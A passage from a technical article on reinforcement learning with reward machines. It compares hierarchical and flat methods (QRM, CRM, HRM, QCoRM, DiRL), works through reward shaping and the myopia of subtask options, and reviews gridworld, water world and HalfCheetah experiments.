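In the earlier example, station A is 3 steps from the start and 12 from the office, while station B is 5 steps from both. All estimates start at 0, and the targets for stepping onto a coffee station depend on what the agent has already learned about the second stage.

| Known routes to the office | QRM target at A | QRM target at B | HRM target at either station |
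|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from B only | 0 | 0.590 | 1 |
| from A and B | 0.282 | 0.590 | 1 |

HRM has its final target from the first visit. QRM must first learn something about the route to the office, but its targets then rank the stations correctly.

If α is 1 and the agent keeps repeating the same 10-step walk through B, the move into the office gets the value 1 on the first walk, and the move before it gets 0.9 on the second. Each further walk gives a value to the move one step earlier, so the first move from B gets 0.656 on the fifth walk, the step onto the coffee station gets 0.590 on the sixth, and the first move from the start gets 0.387 on the tenth. HRM needs only five walks because its two options learn their five-step routes at the same time.

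For the route through A, QRM needs 15 walks and HRM needs 12. The saving is smaller because the longer of the two stages determines HRM's count. Counterfactual updates can reduce QRM's count if the agent also crosses parts of the delivery route before it has coffee.

Once its estimates have settled, QRM sends the agent to B. Unlike HRM, it keeps doing so if the agent discovers A later.

### Potential-based reward shaping

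Another way to speed up flat learning is to add rewards for progress, but these can change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) teaching slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the bicycle can collect more than 100 by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

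The theorem that solves this problem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. The optimal policies then stay exactly the same. The bicycle now loses on the way back what it gained on the way forward. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward is safe in every MDP, although others can be safe in particular ones.

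Klassen presents a proof that takes only a few lines. The optimal Q-function satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This equation has the same form, with the shaped reward in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal Q-function of the shaped task is therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, shaping can't change which action is best.

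Episodes that end need more care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards along an episode of N steps. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the episode starts, so it cannot affect the choice of policy. The term with Φ(s_N) can, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. To prevent this, Φ must be 0 in any state where the episode ends.

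### Potentials computed from the machine

A simple reward machine can supply a potential function automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP of its own, in which the agent can make any set of events happen at will. They compute the value v(u) of each RM state by repeating

v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes, and then set Φ(s, u) = −v(u). For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) is 1 and v(u₀) is 0.9, which gives the potentials of −1 and −0.9 used earlier. Both endings have a potential of 0.

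| Step | Machine's reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ → u₁ (coffee) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ → delivered | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u₀ → broken | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ → broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over a whole episode, the higher reward for waiting in u₁ gives the agent no incentive to collect coffee, although Toro Icarte and colleagues say that this reward creates one. An agent that waits in u₀ forever earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. One that fetches coffee on its first step and then waits forever also earns 0 + 0.9 · 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Every episode that starts in u₀ gains the same 0.9. The return rises from 0.229 to 1.129 via station A and from 0.387 to 1.287 via station B, so B's return is still higher.

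Shaping changes the starting point of learning. Adding Φ(u) to every entry of the shaped table gives values that follow the ordinary update without shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues start every estimate at 2, a deliberately high value that encourages the agent to try untested actions. Starting at 2 with shaping is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁ without it. The true values can't exceed 0.9 and 1, respectively, so these starting estimates are still high enough to encourage exploration, but the agent has less to unlearn.

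The optimal policy is safe despite the rewards of 0.9 and 1 for breaking a decoration, because breaking one is worth no more than waiting forever. Toro Icarte and colleagues regret that they can't give bad endings a different potential, since the theorem requires the same one for all endings. Early in training, the rewards for breaking a decoration could attract an agent whose estimates all start at 0. Starting the estimates at 2 avoids this, because 0.9 is then lower than the estimate for any untried action.

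### Why the completion bonus is not potential-based

HRM's completion bonus also rewards progress through the machine, but that alone does not bring it under the same theorem. Suppose we try to write the bonus as potential-based shaping for the coffee option, with r⁺ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Staying in u₀ earns no extra reward, so γΦ(u₀) − Φ(u₀) = 0 and therefore Φ(u₀) = 0. The bonus for reaching u₁ is then γΦ(u₁) = 1, so Φ(u₁) ≈ 1.11.

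With these potentials, later shaping penalties, discounted to the start, would cancel the bonus exactly. Each further step in u₁ would add 0.9 · 1.11 − 1.11 ≈ −0.11, and the delivery would add −1.11. HRM never applies these penalties to the coffee option, because the option's updates stop when the agent gets the coffee.

The coffee option's episode ends at the exit state, where the potential should be 0 but is 1.11. By Grześ's formula, this leaves the term γ^N · 1.11 = γ^(N−1), where N is the number of steps to the coffee. This term is exactly HRM's local objective, so the option's entire training signal is the term that correct shaping would remove.

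The cut-off also discards the continuation value. The scores below are for a learner that restores this value, with and without the later charges.

| Training signal | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| bonus of 1, then stop (HRM) | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| bonus of 1, then continue without charges | 1.039 | 1.044 |
| bonus of 2, then continue without charges | 1.849 | 1.700 |
| bonus of 1, then continue with charges (shaping) | 0.229 | 0.387 |

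Continuing without the charges gives the right answer for a bonus of 1, but any bonus above about 1.03 sends the agent to A again. With the charges, the agent goes to B whatever the size of the bonus.

### What flat learning costs

Flat learning still has to find the reward, which in the coffee-and-mail task comes only at the end. CRM helps if a step the agent takes would have earned a reward in some other RM state. An agent that enters the office empty-handed gets a counterfactual reward of 1 in u₃, so it can learn the last stage first.

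This does not help if the rewarding event is hard to reach. When the running robot reaches the first of its five points, CRM learns nothing about the reward of 1,000 at the last.

*Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the agent had been trying to reach a state it did reach. The method makes one counterfactual copy of each recorded trajectory for every automaton state and applies the relabelling to the copies as well. The agent can therefore learn from attempts that earned no reward in any automaton state.

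CRM also needs more computation than plain Q-learning, because on every step it makes one update per RM state instead of a single update. With several tasks, it updates the states of every machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues run the updates in parallel, and in 2018 they suggested updating only a random subset of policies when there are too many. HRM needs no less computation, since it makes one update per RM transition.

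The number of RM states can become the main problem. If N subtasks can be done in any order, the machine needs one state for each set of finished subtasks, or 2^N states, and the agent may have to compare up to N! orders. Ten subtasks give 1,024 states and 3,628,800 orders, and the table for the office would have 442,368 entries. Training one option per transition makes this worse, because the machine has N · 2^(N−1) transitions, or 5,120 for ten subtasks. Levina and colleagues propose QCoRM, which shares policies between RM states to avoid this growth.

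Some of the reward lost while learning over the product comes from ignoring structure that the agent already knows. In *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) measure regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with one that acts optimally from the start. If a standard algorithm treats the product as an unstructured MDP, the upper bound on its regret grows with the number of RM states, |U|. Bourel and colleagues instead use the known machine and estimate only how the environment behaves, which lowers the bound by a factor between |U|^(1/2) and |U|^(3/2). For a four-state patrol task, this is a factor of 2 to 8. These are worst-case bounds for tasks that never end, so they do not predict the improvement on a particular task.

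The convergence theorem applies only when the Q-values are stored in a table. In large or continuous environments, a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-values, usually replaces the table. It trains on random samples from a store of past experiences and computes its targets with an older copy of itself, which makes learning more stable. CRM is easy to add because its counterfactual experiences go into the same store. QRM needs a separate network for each RM state.

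Q-values can diverge when a method combines approximate estimates, targets that depend on the method's own estimates, and experience from a different policy (*Learning to Play*, 2026). CRM with a neural network combines all three. Even a much simpler approximation, a weighted sum of fixed features, can be unstable (*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, 2026).

Some guarantees exist under stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues that DQN's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of stored experiences. One condition is that the network can represent the true Q-function exactly. For CRM, a single network would have to do this for every RM state at once, which is hard to check in practice. HRM with neural networks has no general guarantee either.

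## What the experiments found

In most experiments that compare HRM with flat learning, HRM improves faster at first but levels off at a lower score. Myopic options would produce this pattern, but so would too little training or a badly chosen setting, such as network size. The clearest evidence of myopia comes from gridworlds, where researchers can compute the best routes exactly, and from a simulated robot that runs too fast to turn around quickly.

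### Scores that show the loss and scores that hide it

A policy that completes its task by a long route can score well or badly, depending on the measure. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues divided the agent's discounted return by the best possible return. In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues switched to the average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1. They explained the change with an agent that takes 104 steps to complete a task that needs 100. Its average reward per step is 0.96 of the best possible, but the same behaviour has a discounted score of 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

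Some other experiments measure only whether the agent reaches the goal. In the example with two coffee stations, the myopic route takes 15 steps instead of 10, and the table shows how it scores on these measures.

| Measure | Score of the 15-step route |
|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9, relative to the best | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99, relative to the best | 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 |
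| Average reward per step, relative to the best | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |
| Share of episodes that reach the goal | 1 |

Averaging over tasks can also hide part of a loss. Of the four office tasks, only the two that involve coffee have a transition with more than one exit state. If HRM scored 0.8 on those two and 1 on the others, its average would be 0.9.

### Per-event options in the 2018 gridworlds

The 2018 experiments compared QRM with plain Q-learning and with HRL and HRL-RM, the two baselines that train one option per event. The agent worked on the tasks in turn, one per episode. At regular intervals, Toro Icarte and colleagues paused learning and tested the agent on all the tasks.

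| Environment | Tasks | Trials | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office gridworld | 4 | 30 on one map | 50,000 |
| Minecraft-like gridworld | 10 | 3 on each of 10 maps | 1 million |
| Water world | 10 | 10 maps | 2 million |

In the Minecraft-like gridworld, the agent collects wood, grass and iron and uses them at places such as a workbench or a factory. To make a bridge, for example, it has to get iron and wood, in either order, and then go to the factory. Water world has continuous states and needs neural networks, so its results raise different questions.

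In the office environment, QRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, while both option baselines converged to worse policies. Plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps. QRM also did best in the Minecraft-like gridworld, where the option baselines again converged to worse policies.

The office result is good evidence that the options had the wrong objective. Moves in the office are deterministic, so random outcomes cannot distort the estimates, and each option's table has only 432 entries. The agent picks up coffee at most once per episode, so a single shared coffee policy could still follow the best route.

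The baselines' lower score in the Minecraft-like domain is harder to interpret because it could come partly from sharing policies and partly from the way the options are trained. One of the tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues list, making shears, requires the agent to use a workbench twice. The baselines have only one workbench option, which takes the agent to the same workbench from a given position both times. On some maps this could exclude the best route, as it did in the corridor with two offices.

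### HRM in the same gridworlds

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiments with HRM, which has a separate option for each transition and so avoids the sharing problem. They ran 60 trials in the office and 6 on each of 10 Minecraft-like maps. The completion bonus was 1, with no penalty for failure. They also added single-task experiments, because the 2018 results had led some readers to think QRM worked only when an agent learned several tasks at once.

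When the agent had to learn all four office tasks, CRM quickly reached the optimum. HRM also did much better than plain Q-learning and started faster than CRM, but it levelled off at a lower score. When the agent had to learn only the coffee-and-mail task, HRM again led at first, then levelled off below CRM.

Plain Q-learning came closer to CRM in the single-task experiment, probably because CRM had fewer other policies to improve with each step. Plain Q-learning fell much further behind both CRM and HRM in the Minecraft-like gridworld, where the tasks are longer and the agent finds the reward less often.

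The local training reward is the most likely cause of HRM's lower plateau in the office, especially since the coffee transition has two possible exit states. A lack of training is an unlikely explanation because HRM learned faster than CRM at first, and CRM found the optimum with the same learning rate, exploration rate and starting estimates. HRM's structure is also an unlikely cause, since it can represent the optimal policy.

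### A possible reason why shaping hurt HRM

Shaping rewards computed from the reward machine helped Q-learning and CRM in the gridworlds but made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why. In further experiments, shaping slightly improved HRM for some combinations of the completion bonus and starting estimates, but HRM did better without shaping under most settings.

Those two settings suggest an explanation. If the options train on the shaped reward, reaching coffee on step k in the coffee task scores 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9^(k−1). Subtracting 0.9 from every estimate turns this into learning without shaping, but with a much smaller completion bonus.

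| Coffee option | Without shaping | With shaping, after subtracting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion bonus | 1 | 0.1 |
| Starting estimate | 2 | 1.1 |
| Value of a 3-step route to coffee | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Necessary fall in the estimates | 60% | 93% |

Because the starting estimates are high, the agent keeps trying other actions until their estimates fall below the value of the route it has found. If each round of updates lowers an estimate by 10%, the estimates take about 9 rounds to fall that far without shaping and 25 with it. Shaping could make the agent explore for almost three times as long when learning the coffee option, but it would help with the delivery option, whose reward stays at 2 while its starting estimate falls from 2 to 1.

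A larger bonus or a lower starting estimate would remove most of the delay, which fits the finding that shaping sometimes helped. However, this explanation accounts only for slower learning, not for a worse final policy. A direct test would be to run HRM with shaping and a starting estimate just above the highest value the option can earn.

### Route lengths that match the failure

*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) gives exact distances for a map on which HRM fails. The agent moves on an open 41-by-41 grid and has to visit objects of types a, b and c in order. Some maps have one object of each type and others have two. In shorter tasks, the agent visits only a, or a and then b.

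On the map with two objects of each type, HRM headed for the *a* at the top because it was one step closer than the one at the bottom.

| | Through the top a | Through the bottom a |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a | 20 | 21 |
| Total steps for a, then b | 27 | 26 |
| Total steps for a, then b, then c | 40 | 32 |

By saving one step at the start, the agent takes one more step overall in the two-stage task and eight more in the three-stage task. With a single reward at the end, the average reward per step should level off at 26/27 ≈ 0.96 and 32/40 = 0.80 of the best possible. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return would be 0.90 and 0.43 of the best.

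Levina and colleagues report this failure only for multi-stage tasks on maps with two objects of each type. Myopia should appear in these cases because they are the only ones where an option's choice of exit state can affect what follows.

The experiments also tested HRM with three kinds of reward machine: an ordinary one, one that adds a reward for moving closer to the next object, and one that penalizes the agent at every step by its remaining distance. HRM was suboptimal with all three, because helping an option find its target sooner does not make its policy account for later subtasks.

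The distance penalties caused a separate problem that did not depend on options. The agent found a shortest path only after the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 in the two-stage task and to 100,000 in the three-stage task. Levina and colleagues leave the cause for future work, but the reward itself may explain it. With γ = 0.9, an agent next to *a* can step back and forth forever for a total discounted penalty of about 15. If the nearest *b* is 20 steps from *a*, the penalty for moving on is about 100. The agent gets a higher return by never finishing, so even a perfect flat learner would fail to take the shortest path.

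### Water world

In water world, the agent steers a ball around a box in which coloured balls move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. It must touch certain colours in a certain order. In some tasks, touching the wrong colour ends the episode in failure.

In the 2018 experiment, the neural-network version of QRM clearly outperformed the option baselines and a standard deep Q-network. In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained HRM and CRM on 10 maps with 2 trials each. CRM did best when the agent had to learn all ten tasks, while HRM again learned faster at first but settled at a lower score. CRM also reached better policies when the only task was to touch red, green and blue in that order without touching anything else.

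Myopia is a plausible cause, because an agent that hits one ball at full speed may be badly placed for the next, but the experiment does not establish this. Toro Icarte and colleagues had no optimal policy to compare with, so they scaled the scores by the best run of any method. HRM also had to train an additional high-level network while the options' networks were still changing.

Network size also affected the results. CRM matched QRM only with a large network of three 1,024-unit layers, while QRM used six layers of 64 units for each RM state. Shaping made every method worse in the experiment with all ten tasks. The explanation based on initial estimates of 2 cannot account for this, because it depends on how the tables were initialized.

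Another experiment found the opposite ranking. Researchers studying how agents can learn a task's automaton compared options with QRM in water world, using a new random arrangement of the balls in every episode. Options did better, especially when the agent had to touch four colours in order. Options also did better when the researchers supplied the correct automaton, so the need to learn one was not the cause. The researchers suggest that a network can learn how to reach one colour from any arrangement more easily than it can learn which action is best for the whole task. On a fixed map, QRM learned the four-colour task quickly.

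### A robot that overshoots its turning points

HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with six joints, and at every step the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained it with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method that uses one network to estimate values and another to choose continuous actions. They designed two tasks, one that favours CRM and one that favours HRM, and ran each method 20 times on each task.

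In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps. It receives a reward of 1,000 for each complete lap and a small penalty for applying force. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps on average and HRM about 6.

HRM loses time when the robot has to turn around at A or B. With CRM, the robot slows down before it reaches the point so that it can turn back quickly, but with HRM it arrives at full speed and keeps going for several steps before it can stop. The HRM options are trained to trigger the next transition quickly, and they do this well, so more training on the same reward would not teach them to brake.

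In the second task, the robot runs in one direction through points B, C, D and E and receives a reward of 1,000 at F. HRM did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. CRM needed 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall. Passing each point at full speed is close to optimal here, so a myopic option does little harm.

Poor training is an unlikely explanation for HRM's result on the laps, because HRM learned to run well on the straight run with the same robot, learning method and network sizes. But the change in ranking comes partly from CRM's difficulties on the straight run. On the laps, the robot often reaches A while heading for B, and CRM can use that experience to learn about both directions, whereas on the straight run none of CRM's counterfactual experiences earns the main reward until the robot has reached F.

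The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the training reward. Unlike CRM, HRM uses a separate high-level network and gives its options extra rewards. A cleaner test would keep HRM's networks and change only the bonus, making it depend on the robot's speed and position at the turning point.

### When the final reward is hard to find

Flat learning without counterfactual experiences can fail completely when rewards are rare. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran DDPG alone on the lap task for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and its policy was still no better than random. In such cases, a suboptimal policy from HRM is much better than the one flat learning finds.

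The work on learned automata found a milder version of this problem in the office gridworld. The experiments used 50 random maps and 20 runs, with three tasks that involved delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting A, B, C and D in order. Options learned faster than QRM on all three tasks when neither method had extra guidance. Each option could learn from reaching its own subgoal, while QRM first had to complete the whole task.

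Options had a further advantage when the agent also had to learn the automaton. Each time the automaton changed, QRM had to start from scratch, while the options could keep what they had learned about reaching coffee or the office, and only the high-level policy had to start over. But options were usually faster even when the automaton was correct from the start.

CRM also had trouble in tests of hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another. The tests used a Minecraft-like grid of four rooms, each with a patch of lava. On the simplest of three tasks, CRM learned about as fast as the methods with options. It learned more slowly on the two harder tasks, making a cake and making both a book and a quill, because it received no reward for finishing individual stages. The hierarchies helped less when the grid was small, or when there was no lava and the agent could eventually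 finish no matter which order it chose.

In both studies, the researchers scored the agent by its undiscounted reward, which was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In the office, for example, an agent had 250 steps to finish. An agent whose option took it to the wrong coffee station would still score 1 if it reached the office in time. These results are good evidence that options make rewards easier to find, but they would show a myopic detour only if it made the agent run out of time or fail.

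### Later comparisons with HRM

In 2025, Levina and colleagues ran HRM again alongside CRM and QRM on tasks whose parts the agent can complete in any order. HRM converged fastest in a delivery task with two boxes but did not converge with eight. Their own method, QCoRM, reached an optimal policy in both cases, and CRM came next.

HRM's failure with eight boxes comes from the number of options rather than from settling on a myopic policy. HRM needs 4 options for two boxes but 1,024 for eight, and its high-level policy has to learn which ones to use from each position. Dividing a task into more options can therefore remove the speed advantage of using them.

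Levina and colleagues also tested an office with six destinations and several coffee machines. HRM did converge there, but to suboptimal policies. This is consistent with myopia, because the choice of coffee machine determines where the agent starts the remaining deliveries. The evidence is less specific than the 2024 result, where the lengths of the two routes match the choice HRM made.

CRM also learned less from each step in the delivery task, because the boxes disappear after pickup, so CRM can update only the RM states that are still reachable. In the office task, the destinations stay on the map after a visit, so CRM can use every step to update all the RM states.

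Varricchione and colleagues report that a hierarchical algorithm can speed up learning with pushdown reward machines, which add a stack to the finite-state machine. They suggest counterfactual experiences as a future improvement, so their result does not show whether options would still be faster on these machines than a method like CRM, which uses such experiences.

### Computing time

Learning curves usually count environment steps and leave out computing time. Toro Icarte and colleagues also measured average running times, in runs without reward shaping.

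| Environment | Tasks | Flat learning without CRM | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | one | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office | all four | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like | one | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like | all ten | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world | one | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world | all ten | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah | laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
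| HalfCheetah | straight run | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

HRM used the most computing time in the gridworlds and water world because it makes the most updates per step. On the coffee-and-mail task it took 35% longer than CRM, so its early lead would be smaller if measured by computing time.

HRM was the fastest method on both HalfCheetah tasks. Each non-terminal RM state in these tasks has only one useful transition, so HRM has no more options to train than CRM has RM states. This explains why HRM was not slower than CRM, but not why it took less time than DDPG alone.

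How much computing time matters depends on the environment. In a fast simulator, an agent can make up for slow learning by taking more steps. Each step takes much longer on a physical robot, so a method that needs fewer steps can be the better choice even if it requires several times the computation. Running the updates in parallel on more powerful hardware reduces the difference in computing time.

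## Subtask policies that take account of the rest of the task

HRM's options can represent the best behaviour for the whole task, so fixing the myopia only requires changing what they learn. The simplest change is to replace the constant bonus r⁺ with the discounted continuation value of the exit state. QRM in effect does this when its target includes the value of the next RM state. But options trained with this value are harder to reuse when the later stages change.

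Researchers have tried to keep more of the reuse that makes separate training attractive. One approach adjusts an option's bonus after each episode, based on how the whole episode went. Another gives a single policy a description of the remaining task, so that it can act differently depending on which stages follow.

### A bonus that depends on the whole episode

In October 2025, Levina and colleagues published Q-learning with coupled reward machines (QCoRM), which adjusts the bonus. In their delivery task, the agent collects boxes from a grid and brings them to a station one at a time. QCoRM learns one low-level policy for each box and one for the station, so it needs nine policies for eight boxes. An ordinary reward machine for the same task needs at least 2⁸ = 256 states.

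A coupled reward machine splits each state where the agent has a choice into one state per remaining subtask. With two boxes left, the agent is in the states "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2" at the same time, and every step trains both policies.

The high-level policy keeps an estimate η(u) of the number of steps from each RM state u to the goal. After an episode, it moves the estimate for every RM state the agent visited toward the number of steps the agent needed from there. When the agent is not exploring, the policy picks the subtask with the lowest estimate. In the two-box example, η is 12 for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, so the agent fetches box 2 first.

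When a subtask ends, its policy receives a final reward with no term for future value, just as in HRM. The size of this reward depends on four lengths:

- k is the number of steps the subtask took, and k* is the number it takes in the best solution of the whole task.
- K is the length of the episode, and K* is the length of the shortest expected episode.

With δ = max(k* − k, K − K*), the final reward is

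- r⁺, if δ = 0;
- γ^(δ+1) · r⁺ + r_min · (γ^(1−k) − γ^δ) / (1 − γ), otherwise.

Here r_min is the lowest reward for a single step, which must be zero or negative. If the subtask ended too early or the episode ran too long, the reward shrinks according to the larger of the two differences. K is unknown until the episode ends, so the agent stores the last step of each subtask and trains on it afterwards.

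In the example with two coffee stations, γ is 0.9 and steps carry no penalty, so r_min is 0. The best solution is to go to station B, which gives k* = 5 and K* = 10.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to coffee, k | 3 | 5 |
| Episode length, K | 15 | 10 |
| δ | max(2, 5) = 5 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Final reward, with r⁺ = 1 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 | 1 |
| Score at the start | 0.81 · 0.531 ≈ 0.430 | 0.656 |

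The option now goes to B. HRM's constant bonus could not produce this result, which requires the bonus at A to be less than 0.81 times the bonus at B.

Theorem 3 of Levina and colleagues states that this final reward preserves the global optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning for every subtask. The proof has two parts:

1. **The reference lengths k* and K* are known.** Without step penalties, a policy that finishes a subtask m steps early gains a factor of γ^(−m) from discounting. If this makes the episode longer than necessary, δ is at least m, so the final reward shrinks by a factor of γ^(m+1) or more. The policy therefore loses more than it gained. A quick policy may also avoid some step penalties, and the term with r_min subtracts the most it could have saved that way.
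2. **The agent has to estimate k* and K*.** It updates both estimates whenever it follows its best-known order of subtasks and finishes an episode at least as short as its current K*. This estimate can only fall, and it can't fall below the true minimum. Levina and colleagues argue that it settles at the minimum and that the policies are then globally optimal.

### Limits of the optimality guarantee

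The following checks are a new analysis, not a published result. They suggest that the guarantee needs more assumptions than the theorem states.

The clearest problem is that QCoRM learns one policy for each subtask, even if the subtask occurs twice. In the corridor with a coffee station and an office at each end, a shared coffee policy rules out the 15-step solution, whatever the final reward. The first part of the proof does not cover this case because it assumes that each subtask has a single policy that belongs to the best solution. Levina and colleagues present this kind of policy sharing as an advantage because their agent learns two policies instead of three to reach a, then b, then a again.

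In the delivery task, sharing one policy does no harm. The agent returns to the station after every box. Because the station is a single cell, the same policy is right each time.

A second problem is that the final reward depends on the episode length. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows random rewards whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. Under QCoRM, the reward for stepping onto a coffee station also depends on the agent's earlier and later actions. Levina and colleagues reply that Q-learning averages out such differences. This is plausible in a deterministic environment once the other policies have settled, but random outcomes can distort the reference length K*.

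Suppose stations A and B are both 3 steps from the start. The office is always 7 steps from A. From B, a lift takes the agent to the office in 3 or 17 steps, with equal probability.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 10 | 6 or 20, average 13 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.387 | 0.363 |
| QCoRM score with K* = 10 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| QCoRM score with K* = 6 | 0.478 | 0.488 |

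The theorem defines K* as the shortest *expected* length, which is 10, and with that value the agent correctly prefers A. But the update rule uses only episodes that are no longer than the current estimate, so short trips through B lower the estimate toward 6 and long ones never raise it. Once the estimate is close to 6, the agent prefers B.

The shortest episode is also not always the best one. In the earlier example with penalties, a 3-step route had a penalty of 0.05 per step and a 6-step route had none, and the 6-step route had the higher return. QCoRM would use the 3-step route as the reference and reduce the bonus for the 6-step route.

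Finally, the second part of the proof assumes that episodes get shorter because each subtask gets shorter, but in the coffee example the best episode needs a *longer* coffee stage. If the agent has found only station A, its reference lengths are 3 and 15, and going to A earns the full bonus. The bonus starts to favour B only after the agent has reached B through exploration and then finished in fewer than 15 steps. With enough exploration the agent will eventually do this, but the training reward does not lead it to B.

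The guarantee is most convincing for deterministic tasks in which every step carries the same penalty, the agent always starts in the same place, and each subtask has only one best ending. The fixed start, which the experiments also use, matters because η stores one number per RM state, whatever the agent's position.

### QCoRM against HRM and DiRL

Levina and colleagues compare QCoRM with CRM, QRM, HRM and DiRL. DiRL, which comes from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), turns a task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the environment and whose edges are subtasks. It trains one policy for each edge e, estimates the probability P(e) that the policy succeeds, and sets the edge's weight to −log P(e). Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total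 weight is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL searches for this path with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

DiRL trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's cost, and it starts training from the states where the previous policies ended. Each policy therefore adapts to the exit states of earlier policies but not to later stages. In the coffee example, both stations belong to the same region, so the edge to that region has a cost of 0 if its policy reliably reaches either station. The search therefore does not favor B.

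Levina and colleagues gave each run up to a million steps and 40 hours, and report the median of ten runs.

| Task | QCoRM | HRM | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 2 boxes | optimal | converges fastest | suboptimal |
| Delivery, 8 boxes | optimal | does not converge | does not converge |
| Office, 3 destinations | converges faster than CRM | suboptimal | converges |
| Office, 6 destinations | converges faster than CRM | suboptimal | does not converge |
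| Water world, 3 or 5 colours | converges fastest | suboptimal | suboptimal |
| HalfCheetah, 4 positions | completes the task | fails | fails |

In HalfCheetah with only three positions, QCoRM learned more slowly than CRM at first. The robot receives penalties at every step, so learning early from all experiences helps, but QCoRM does not use the most valuable ones until the episode ends.

DiRL did poorly in this comparison, but Jothimurugan and colleagues found that it outperformed both QRM and HRM as tasks became more complex. The number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the task. However, DiRL trains one policy at a time, while QCoRM trains the policies for all the remaining subtasks at once. This puts DiRL at a disadvantage when the agent can complete many subtasks in any order and the number of steps is limited.

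The advantage of QCoRM over HRM could come from sharing policies rather than the corrected bonus. To separate these effects, Levina and colleagues tested QCoRM-0, which keeps the coupled machine but gives a constant reward of 1 for each subtask. In water world, QCoRM-0 settled on worse policies than QCoRM. In HalfCheetah, it reached the leftmost position without slowing down and so lost time afterwards. Comparing QCoRM with QCoRM-0 gives better evidence of myopia in continuous environments than the earlier comparisons between HRM and CRM, because only the final reward differs.

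QCoRM's computing time grows linearly with the number of subtasks, while HRM's and CRM's grow exponentially. Ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes did not fit into memory. Each QCoRM update takes little computation, but QCoRM's table of η values still has one entry per RM state, so it can also become very large.

### Telling the policy what remains

A policy can take the rest of the task as an input instead of receiving a corrected bonus. It can then go to station A if the mail room is next and to station B if the office is next, without separate training for each case. Most work on this idea specifies tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

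Xu and Fekri apply this to options. Each of their options has a current subgoal p and also takes as input the list ξ of subgoals that come after it. A separate value function V(s; ξ) estimates the return from completing the list from state s. When a step reaches p, the option's target is

r + γ · V(s′; ξ)

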